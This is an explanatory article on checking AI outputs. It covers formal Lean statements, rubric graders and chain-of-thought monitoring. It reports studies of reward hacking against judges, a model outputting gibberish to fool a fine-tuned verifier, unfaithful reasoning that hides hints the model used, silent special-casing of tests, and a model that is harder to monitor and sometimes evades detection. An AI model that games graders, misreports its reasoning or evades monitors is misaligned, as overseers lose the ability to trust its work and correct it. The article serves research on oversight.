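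When a result does have a Lean file, a successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms it uses, barring the kernel and axiom faults described earlier. It does not show that the statement matches the manuscript, or that the result is new or important. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI's catalog of formalizations lists its own review status as unchecked. Readers therefore have to check each formal statement, and the definitions it depends on, against the manuscript themselves.

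An earlier OpenAI release made that comparison easier. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file that lists twelve main results, with the name, location and axioms of each Lean theorem, so a reader had twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. The file listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had looked at the statements but peer review had not begun.

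*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary review of 201 main results from 173 Lean projects in the October release. The review used a language model to compare the formal statements mostly with the descriptions in the Lean files, which nobody had independently checked against the manuscripts. In one clear mismatch, the manuscript claims that a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape made of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts) with certain properties exists. The Lean theorem requires the other properties but allows any number of dimensions, so it proves a weaker claim.

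OpenAI's notes on the project acknowledge the omission. Someone who read only the theorem would not find it, because the theorem reads `main : MainStatement` and the content is in definitions elsewhere. An AI reviewer with access to the whole project missed it and reported that the formal result matched the claim. Shen and colleagues built a tool that follows the definitions a theorem depends on and leaves out the proofs. For this theorem, it reduced 4,550 declarations to 24.

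A formal proof can also establish the right result without confirming the written argument. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with its Lean proof and found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, the Lean check supports the result but does not show that the steps in the paper are correct.

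### Finding the mismatch

Counterexample search takes little compute and can find formal statements that are too strong. A program tries specific values and reports any that make the statement false, such as 997 points in the same place. The search cannot detect a statement that is too weak, because such a statement is usually true. For example, a formal statement of the triangle inequality that omits the problem's question about equality has no counterexample.

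A suspiciously easy proof can reveal that a formal statement is too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős whose Lean version was weaker than he had intended. Nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI prover, found a trivial proof. This method works only if someone is surprised by the proof and investigates.

Authors can also test a specification before anyone tries to prove that a program meets it. For sorting, they can check that it accepts correct pairs of inputs and outputs and rejects incorrect ones. With [3, 1, 2] as input, it should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject the empty list. The specification that requires only order fails this test because it accepts the empty list. As with unit tests, the author still has to think of an example that reveals the error. But a single example can prove that a theorem is not vacuous, since an object that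 satisfies all the hypotheses shows that they don't contradict each other.

Another approach is for two people to write the specification separately and try to prove that their versions are equivalent. One might require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, and the other might require it to contain the same set of numbers. The proof would fail because only the second version accepts the output [1] for the input [1, 1]. They would then know that they disagree about repeats. If both had forgotten about repeats, the proof would succeed and the mistake would remain.

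The comparison has to cover wrong outputs as well as right ones. Any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, whatever they are about, because each is true and so implies the other. By that standard, Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) mentions BEq+, a measure that compares a generated statement with a reference statement, but new research may have no trusted reference.

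Language models can compare a formal statement directly with the informal claim, though they make many mistakes. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 statements from real Lean projects, of which 110 did not match their sources. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the 197 statements correctly. Answering "no match" every time would have scored 56%. Sol's true accuracy could be lower, because another model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference answers and a person decided only the cases where Astra was unsure. If both models misunderstood a statement in the same way, Sol's wrong answer would be counted as correct.

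Ammanamanchi and colleagues had similar difficulties with an older model, GPT-5.2. It found 91% of the known errors in their test set, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. Such a model can direct a human reviewer to likely problems if the reviewer has time to check about three false alarms for every real error.

A human reader can ask what the claim was for, and can skip the proof. How much they must check depends on how many definitions the statement relies on. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a theorem about Brownian motion, the random movement of particles, depends on 227 definitions and results. A selection tool reduced these to 14 for a person to check.

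Researchers are especially well placed to check whether a formal statement matches their own paper, because they know what they meant. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents each hypothesis of a Lean theorem beside the assumption it expresses in the paper, and marks any hypothesis that the paper leaves implicit. In one project with about 26,000 lines of Lean, this let an author confirm a theorem's assumptions one at a time without reading the proofs.

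Comparing formal statements with their sources by hand is slow, but it finds errors that Lean accepts. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that translated 20 research papers into Lean. All 494 formalized items compiled, but experts who compared them with the papers judged 473 of them faithful.

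## What a rubric grader scores

Checking whether a formal statement matches a research paper takes a reader who understands both, and plenty of other work needs a reader too. Suppose a programmer must submit the sorting function with a short explanation for the colleague who will maintain it. Unit tests can't check whether the explanation is clear, and no theorem in Lean expresses clarity. Medical advice and research summaries raise the same problem. Someone could write the METR maintainers' complaints about verbose patches as criteria, but hardly as tests.

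The main argument for using a rubric grader is that it can apply such criteria to thousands of answers. People can also inspect the criteria. If they disagree with a score, they can see which criterion the answer failed, whereas a single overall rating gives them nothing specific to dispute.

### From criteria to a score

Each task needs its own rubric, or list of criteria. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Because experts' time is expensive, developers increasingly have language models write rubrics instead.

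The rubric grader, which researchers usually call the judge, receives the task, the answer and the criteria. For each criterion, it writes a short explanation and returns true or false. A program then adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the total weight. A rubric for the explanation of the sorting function might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains how the function puts the numbers in order | 5 |
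| Says that repeated numbers stay in the list | 3 |
| Says what happens to an empty list | 2 |

A correct explanation that omits the empty list scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. Another explanation covers all three points but includes the false statement that a list twice as long takes only twice as long to sort. The function uses insertion sort, so doubling the length of a shuffled list roughly quadruples the time. The error is serious because a colleague who believes the explanation might run the function on ten million numbers and wait for hours. The explanation still scores 1.0 because no criterion mentions speed.

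Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that also allows negative weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer earns the points by avoiding it. If the rubric above also had "Makes a false claim about speed" with a weight of −5, the sound explanation would score 13/15, or 0.87, and the misleading one 10/15, or 0.67. The sound explanation now scores higher, but only because the rubric's author thought of errors about speed. A blank page would score 5/15, or 0.33, because it makes no false claim about speed.

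A high score means that one judge read the text and found that it met the rubric's criteria. Another judge might disagree, and the answer may contain errors that no criterion covers. The score also does not show that any reasoning in the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

### When the judge is wrong

A bad answer can score well because the judge credits it with a criterion it doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their study to measure these two faults separately.

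Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers at regular intervals with the same rubrics. Because only the judge differed, a gap between the training score and the panel's score pointed to judge error. The panel can be wrong too, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

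With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. The share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

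The growth suggests that the model was learning to write answers that triggered the judge's errors. The starting levels are weaker evidence, because a judge that sometimes passes a criterion by chance will fill the newly credited group with mistakes even if the model has learned nothing. But chance alone would not make the share of mistakes climb during training.

GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three recurring failures. The examples here apply them to the sorting explanation:

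| What the judge did | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks about repeated and negative numbers, and the answer mentions only repeats |
| Treated something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks what happens to an empty list, and the answer says only that the function "works on any list" |
| Accepted a related point as the exact one | 29.4% | The criterion asks how the function finds the place for each number, and the answer says only that sorting involves comparisons |

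The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

To examine the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare the original model's answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge, once using the rubric and once without it. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not.

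The panel also rated the answers without the rubric, scoring several qualities from 1 to 7. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Training with a stronger judge did less damage. In science, overall quality fell by 0.31 points with the strong judge, compared with 1.65 with the weak one. The model trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original model.

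The content of the rubrics probably explains this. In a sample covering 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight went to what an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% went to being correct or leaving out unwanted material. Listing what belongs in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of content criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the criteria about errors and unwanted material fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

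The answers also became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. A longer answer contains more false claims even if the error rate stays the same, so this count doesn't show that the model became less accurate, but a patient would still read more false statements. Language models rather than doctors gave the ratings without a rubric, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per setting.

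Even a perfect judge would give 1.0 to the sorting explanation with the false claim about speed, because that explanation meets all three criteria.

### Biases planted in a judge

Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, flattery and answers that praise themselves. Several such biases usually act together, and nobody can observe an answer's true quality directly, so it is hard to tell which bias a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting one known bias at a time. The training reward was

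$$\text{reward} = \text{ordinary judge's score} + 0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The features were certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and explicit self-praise. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each feature on instruction-following tasks and on medical tasks, which made eight combinations.

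In six of the eight, the model learned to collect the bonus. The reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following tasks and layout in the medical ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were so rare in those settings that the model would have needed longer to come across them.

The exploitation began as early as step 68 of training and as late as step 478. To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. In the instruction-following tasks, the odds of finding a favoured word were 1.09 times as high in good answers as in poor ones, and exploitation began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and exploitation began at step 478. When a feature already tends to appear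 in good answers, training may reinforce it along with them. The other runs fit this pattern, but six runs are too few to rule out other explanations.

The bonuses also affected how well the models did their job. Medical training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A real judge's bias may be weaker and less consistent than a fixed bonus of 0.5, so it could take longer to cause this much harm.

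### Judges beside stricter checks

A judge's mistakes are easier to count in mathematics, where an answer key usually settles whether an answer is correct. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with programs that use hand-written rules to recognise equivalent answers. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct. But the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average, because they can miss equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

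Huang and colleagues then had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. A model trained with both checks averaged 58.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1% for one trained with the rules alone.

They tried to improve on this by fine-tuning the small model as a judge. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it passed were correct. But after about 450 rounds of training, the model being trained against this judge began to pass by writing a single symbol or gibberish. Its reward surged while its real accuracy fell, and the training eventually collapsed.

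Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool with wrong answers that opened with a claim to be correct. In separate tests, such answers fooled it 35% of the time, up from 22% before fine-tuning. Two other fine-tuned judges, which gave a verdict without writing out reasoning, fell for the main attacks about 1% of the time or less. All these judges were small models from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment still shows why a judge needs testing on answers designed to fool it.

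Another way to limit the damage is to use a judge only for the parts of a task that nothing stricter can check. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that run errands on a simulated smartphone, such as rescheduling a flat viewing. A program checks every action that changes something against a list of required actions. It checks details such as identifiers exactly, and checks order and timing where they matter. A language model judges only flexible content, such as the wording of a message, with added checks against hacking.

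On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those this combined verifier passed were correct, compared with 53% of those passed by a language model judging whole attempts by itself. The 99% may not hold once an agent trains against the verifier, since the fine-tuned mathematics judge also did well on a fixed set of answers before it failed in training.

### Rubrics that require an error

A rubric can award points for an error, which is worse than overlooking it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents could not answer. One question asked for a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients, so an honest answer would explain that they don't support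 any number. A rubric by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as though a lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. An answer that gave 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

For each question, the benchmark has a set of rules about which claims the documents support. A strong model, Claude Opus 5, read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. A rubric counted as exploited if this answer broke the rules but scored at least as well as an honest one. Across 150 questions, 8% to 26% of the rubrics were exploited, depending on which of eleven models wrote them.

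Qin and colleagues chose questions that press for an unsupported answer, so these are not failure rates for ordinary questions. The rates also depend on which model checks whether an answer broke the rules. With the same answers and scores, the share of rubrics exploited in one set of 45 was 33% with one checking model, 67% with another and 76% with a third.

Qin and colleagues also tried telling the rubric writers to reward faithful handling of the evidence. On the 45 hardest questions, the exploited share fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Sonnet 5's drop was unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers did not check whether the new rubrics gave too much credit to answers that refuse questions the documents do answer.

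### Changing the criteria and stopping in time

A rubric that never changes gives the model a fixed target. If a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies a criterion such as "well-organized", training will reinforce such summaries on every question with that criterion, whatever they contain. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step. It grades all answers to the same question with the same reduced rubric, because training compares those answers with one another.

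This should favour answers that are better in many ways over answers that rely on one trick. Suppose an answer beats the average for its question by d_k points on criterion k, and each criterion drops out independently with probability f. The answer's total lead then has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k d_k \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 1 point on a single criterion and another leads by 0.1 points on each of ten. If f is 0.5, both have an average lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and about 0.16 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this argument as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

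They trained models on medical and science rubrics and had a stronger judge grade them on separate sets of questions. The largest benefit came in science, with a model of 8 billion parameters:

| Stronger judge's score in science | No dropout | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score during training | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Fall from the highest score by step 600 | 21.5 points | 16.4 points |
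| Average over steps 400 to 600 | 50.4% | 57.4% |

In medicine, the same model's average over those steps rose by only 2 points. Dropping 60% of the criteria there gave slightly worse results than dropping none, probably because too few criteria remained to cover the task.

Dropout works less well when a rubric has overlapping criteria. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results in both subjects and at every model size.

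Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout. At its peak, the science model trained without dropout scored 10 points above the dropout model's average near the end of training. But the training judge's score kept rising after the peak, so it didn't show when to stop, and the stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much to run.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop training without a stronger judge. The model writes answers given the rubric, and the researchers measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to produce such answers without being given the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score.

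Neither method can add a missing criterion. None of the sorting rubric's three criteria covers the false claim about speed, so that claim would not affect the score, no matter how often criteria were dropped or when training stopped.

### Better rubrics

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training begins. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another confirms that the defect is real. A third model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. For the sorting explanation, the first model might well make a false claim about speed, and the revised rubric would then cover speed.

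In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, rubrics that a model wrote in one go identified the better answer 70.11% of the time, and repaired rubrics did so 77.09% of the time. The best competing method reached 73.97%, and guessing would give 50%. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average in one case, so most of the gain came from sharper criteria. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed answer, accuracy fell to 71.69%.

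Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. They also led on every score that adjusted for length or formatting, which *Rubric Armor* treats as indirect evidence that they exploited their rubrics less. But language models perform every step of the repair, so a defect that none of them detects will stay unpenalised.

Experts may recognise such defects, but their rubrics can also have gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate that the physicians who wrote HealthBench gave 22.5% of the weight to correctness and things to avoid, compared with 8.6% in the machine-written rubrics. Most of the weight in the physicians' rubrics still rewarded answers for what they included. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, rubrics based on the benchmark's own hand-checked rules were not exploited on any of the 45 hardest questions. That result is partly circular, because the same rules defined what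 counted as an exploit. None of these studies compared a model trained on expert criteria with one trained on generated criteria for the same questions, so the benefit of paying experts remains uncertain.

Rubrics seem to work better than having a judge give each answer one overall rating. *Rubrics as Rewards*, an earlier study that Qin and colleagues cite, reported a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on overall ratings. But HealthBench scores also come from a rubric, so the test may favour models that learned from rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model kept improving on HealthBench when it trained with the strong judge, but when the panel judged without a rubric, it preferred the answers the model had given before training. Doctors would have to compare the answers without seeing the rubric to find out which are better.

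## Written reasoning and the process that produced the answer

A trainer can use a rubric to try to reward good thinking as well as a good result. For the sorting function, the trainer might add the criterion "Compares at least two methods before choosing one". A grader can see whether the submitted text contains such a comparison, but not whether the comparison affected the choice. The model may have reproduced the first sorting function it learned in training and written the comparison afterwards.

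### The explanation, the working and the computation

People use the word "reasoning" for three different things:

- The explanation is what the model tells the user, such as a paragraph on why the function uses insertion sort.
- The working is the longer text that many recent models write before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. It can include calculations, false starts and remarks about the task, and users may never see it.
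- The internal computation is the arithmetic inside the model that produces every word of both texts.

A language model's written reasoning can be part of how it finds an answer, because the model writes a small piece of text at a time and each piece depends on the text before it. If it writes that 17 × 24 = 408, it can use that number ten lines later without recalculating it. But it can also settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that leads to it.

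None of the three verifiers examines the internal computation that produced the answer. Unit tests run the function without checking any written reasoning. A proof checker examines only the formal proof, which is the solution itself, and ignores any comments around it. A rubric grader reads whatever text the trainers give it, which may be the explanation alone or the working as well, so grading "the process" usually means grading text about it.

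Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it accurately describes what influenced the answer. Reasoning can be correct and clear but still unfaithful. For example, every statement about sorting in the paragraph on insertion sort might be true, even if the reason given for the model's choice is wrong.

### Why rewarding good reasoning may not produce it

The main argument against grading the process through text has three steps:

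1. The grader rewards text that looks like good reasoning.
2. A model can write such text after reaching its answer by other means.
3. The reward therefore does not distinguish a model that reasoned well from one that only wrote as if it had.

A careful grader can do more than Step 1 suggests. It can redo a calculation, notice a contradiction, or reject a claim that the function keeps repeated numbers when the code drops them. But all of these checks compare the text with the problem or the code, not with what happened inside the model.

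A persuasive text can also make the grader less careful. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. When an agent submits code for review, it attaches an account of what it did and why, and human reviewers tend to accept the agent's stated intentions.

Models acting as reviewers may have the same weakness. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. The reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it read a record of the actions, and 51% when it also read the full working. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the difference. In other tests the article mentions, reading the working helped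 to find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

Step 2 has experimental support, though models do not always behave this way. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work showing that models decide on answers before they generate the reasoning. It also describes an experiment that corrupted written steps and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. The effect disappeared 70–85% of the way through the working, so later steps no longer influenced the answer. Earlier tests on Claude models cut the working short or inserted mistakes, and found that the working's influence on the answer varied considerably by task.

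Step 3 doesn't quite follow from the other two. Suppose a model that really compares sorting methods writes an acceptable comparison 90% of the time, while a model that doesn't compare them does so 60% of the time. The first model still earns more reward on average. That advantage disappears only as the second model gets better at writing comparisons it never used.

How soon that happens depends on what the text has to contain. A sentence such as "I considered merge sort but preferred something simpler" is very easy to write. A valid twenty-line derivation of a new result is very hard to write unless the model has worked out the mathematics, either on the page or internally. The argument therefore applies most strongly to grading a model's account of its motives and history, and least to grading a derivation.

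### When the written steps carry the result

In a mathematical proof, each step follows from earlier ones, so a reader who has checked every step has checked the conclusion. How the model came to write the steps makes no difference to this check, and the same is true when Lean's kernel checks a proof.

The explanation of the sorting function might say, "I chose insertion sort because it is fast on short lists." Anyone can test whether it is fast on short lists. This sentence also makes a claim about why the model chose insertion sort, which no fact about sorting can confirm.

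Mathematics is therefore the natural place to grade steps. In the research behind OpenAI's claim that process supervision improves results on MATH, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the steps of about 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and, in nearly all of the work, stopped at the first negative one. The 800,000 labels trained a second model to estimate the probability, p, that a step is correct. Its score for a whole solution is the product of these estimates:

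$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to a score of 0.60. If the estimate for one step drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.13, so a single doubtful step can give an otherwise sound solution a low score.

For comparison, another grader learned only whether complete solutions were right, which a program usually decided from the final answer. The researchers then generated many solutions to each test problem, let each grader pick its favourite, and checked the final answer of the one it picked. The step-trained grader's choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from exams newer than the model's training data, the results were:

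| How the researchers picked a solution | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Grader trained on steps | 72.9% |
| Grader trained on whole solutions | 63.8% |
| Most common answer among the solutions | 61.3% |

The two graders had learned from different collections of solutions, so the comparison was uneven. The researchers repeated it with smaller models and identical data, using the large step-trained grader instead of people to label the solutions. Graders trained on steps again did better than those trained on whole solutions. Among the graders trained on whole solutions, those that learned from the large grader's labels did better than those that learned from a check of the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which a final-answer check labels as correct.

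These results are good evidence that step grades help to find correct answers. They do not show that the written steps produced those answers, because the researchers never looked inside the model. They also did not train the model that wrote the solutions against the step grader, so the results do not show what it would have learned to write if they had. Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision is inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. But it directly rewards text that people endorse, which is often enough in mathematics.

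Human labelling is expensive, so later work automates it. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) gives a language model the problem and the valid steps so far, and asks whether the next step follows logically. This check can catch faulty steps that an answer key misses, but it is weaker than a proof checker because the language model can make any mistake a rubric grader can.

### How often models mention a hint

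Researchers cannot yet read a model's reasons directly, but they can change one influence on its answer and check whether that influence appears in the written reasoning. For example, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether it mentioned the hint in its reasoning. For the sorting task, the hint might be a note in the project's files recommending insertion sort.

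In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this test on two models. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints, but often wrote false justifications for the answers instead of mentioning the hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

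Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

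The explanation that a user sees can leave out much more than the model's written working does. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, the final answer did not acknowledge the hint, and in 11.8%, neither the answer nor the working did. The two texts diverged in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

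Young suggests in *Lie to Me* that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it in their answers, but the figures do not establish suppression. A final answer is usually much shorter than the working, so it will leave out many things for brevity alone. The omission matters just as much either way to someone who reads only the answer.

The rates also depend heavily on how researchers count. *Lie to Me* reports that models acknowledged 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency, while *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports 72.2% for such hints in the working alone. The two papers select and classify cases differently, and one may count a passing mention that the other would reject. Young also applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a professor's authority, some of the methods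 agreed only slightly more often than chance.

If a model's working doesn't mention a hint, that doesn't prove the working is unrelated to the answer. According to Exame, a 2026 paper by Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that the hint test had counted as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. If the note in the project's files makes a model think harder about insertion sort, and the model then writes down real advantages of the algorithm, its working is incomplete but not invented.

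Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on whether the hint helps. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A stored answer or a copied fix is a helpful hint, so high acknowledgement rates in tests with misleading hints may be weak evidence that a model would admit to using either.

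### What training does to the working

Written reasoning is faithful if it reports the real influences on an answer. It doesn't have to be fully faithful for developers to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. If a model writes "I'll store the expected outputs" in its reasoning, a monitor can predict special-casing, even if the reasoning leaves out much else.

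A trainer who finds such a sentence may want to penalise it. Suppose the sorting function earns 1 point for passing its tests and loses half a point if a grader finds a plan to store the answers in the working:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a general sorting function | 1 |
| Stores the answers and says so in the working | 0.5 |
| Stores the answers and doesn't mention it | 1 |

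A penalty for reasoning that admits to special-casing the tests discourages open special-casing, but silent special-casing still earns as much reward as an honest solution. If the model often fails to find a general method, special-casing silently earns more on average than attempting an honest solution. The trainer may then see fewer suspicious sentences even though special-casing has not decreased, and will have lost the evidence that revealed the problem. A bonus for reasoning that looks careful has a similar flaw, because the model can earn it by changing only the text.

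OpenAI gives much the same warning in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, which calls direct grading of the chain of thought one of the clearest risks to monitorability. OpenAI had discovered that it accidentally exposed the chain of thought to some of the graders used in training its recent models, but argued that this had not damaged monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. This is little reason to think that deliberate, sustained pressure on the text would be safe, because accidental grading in part of the training is a much weaker test.

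Training on outcomes alone does not directly reward or penalize the written reasoning, and researchers disagree about how it affects that reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which RLVR reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. But in the 2025 Anthropic study, training on outcomes made the reasoning somewhat more faithful before the improvement levelled off. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes better monitorability as a by-product of RLVR. OpenAI's earlier evaluation found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. These studies used different models and measured different things, so their findings may all be correct for the cases they examined.

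OpenAI also found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that writes more sometimes matches a larger one that writes less, and its behaviour is easier to predict from the text. But it costs more to run, and OpenAI calls the extra cost a "monitorability tax".

### Keeping graders away from the working

If rewarding a model's written reasoning makes it less reliable as evidence, developers can let monitors read it and keep it out of the reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, offers early guidelines for the safety documents that OpenAI thinks developers should produce before continuing a frontier training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under one guideline, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI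 describes these guidelines as best practices and expects them to change, and the earlier accident shows that such a rule needs checking.

A drawback of this rule is that the grader, which cannot read the working, will give full marks to a solution even if the model admits there that it took a shortcut, unless the shortcut is visible in the solution itself. A monitor can alert staff, who can then repair the task or its tests, but the admission should not lower that solution's score. Even with this separation, training on the answer can change how the working is worded, because the same model writes both.

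Even without such grading, a model's working can become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its working and was less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The model's technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

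OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal coding tasks. A fall in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour if the model's working reveals less, at least where the monitor relied on that working. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

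Part of the decline may come from models becoming more capable. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative. One is solving problems without writing out any reasoning, which improved with some architecture changes and when the underlying model predicted text better. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

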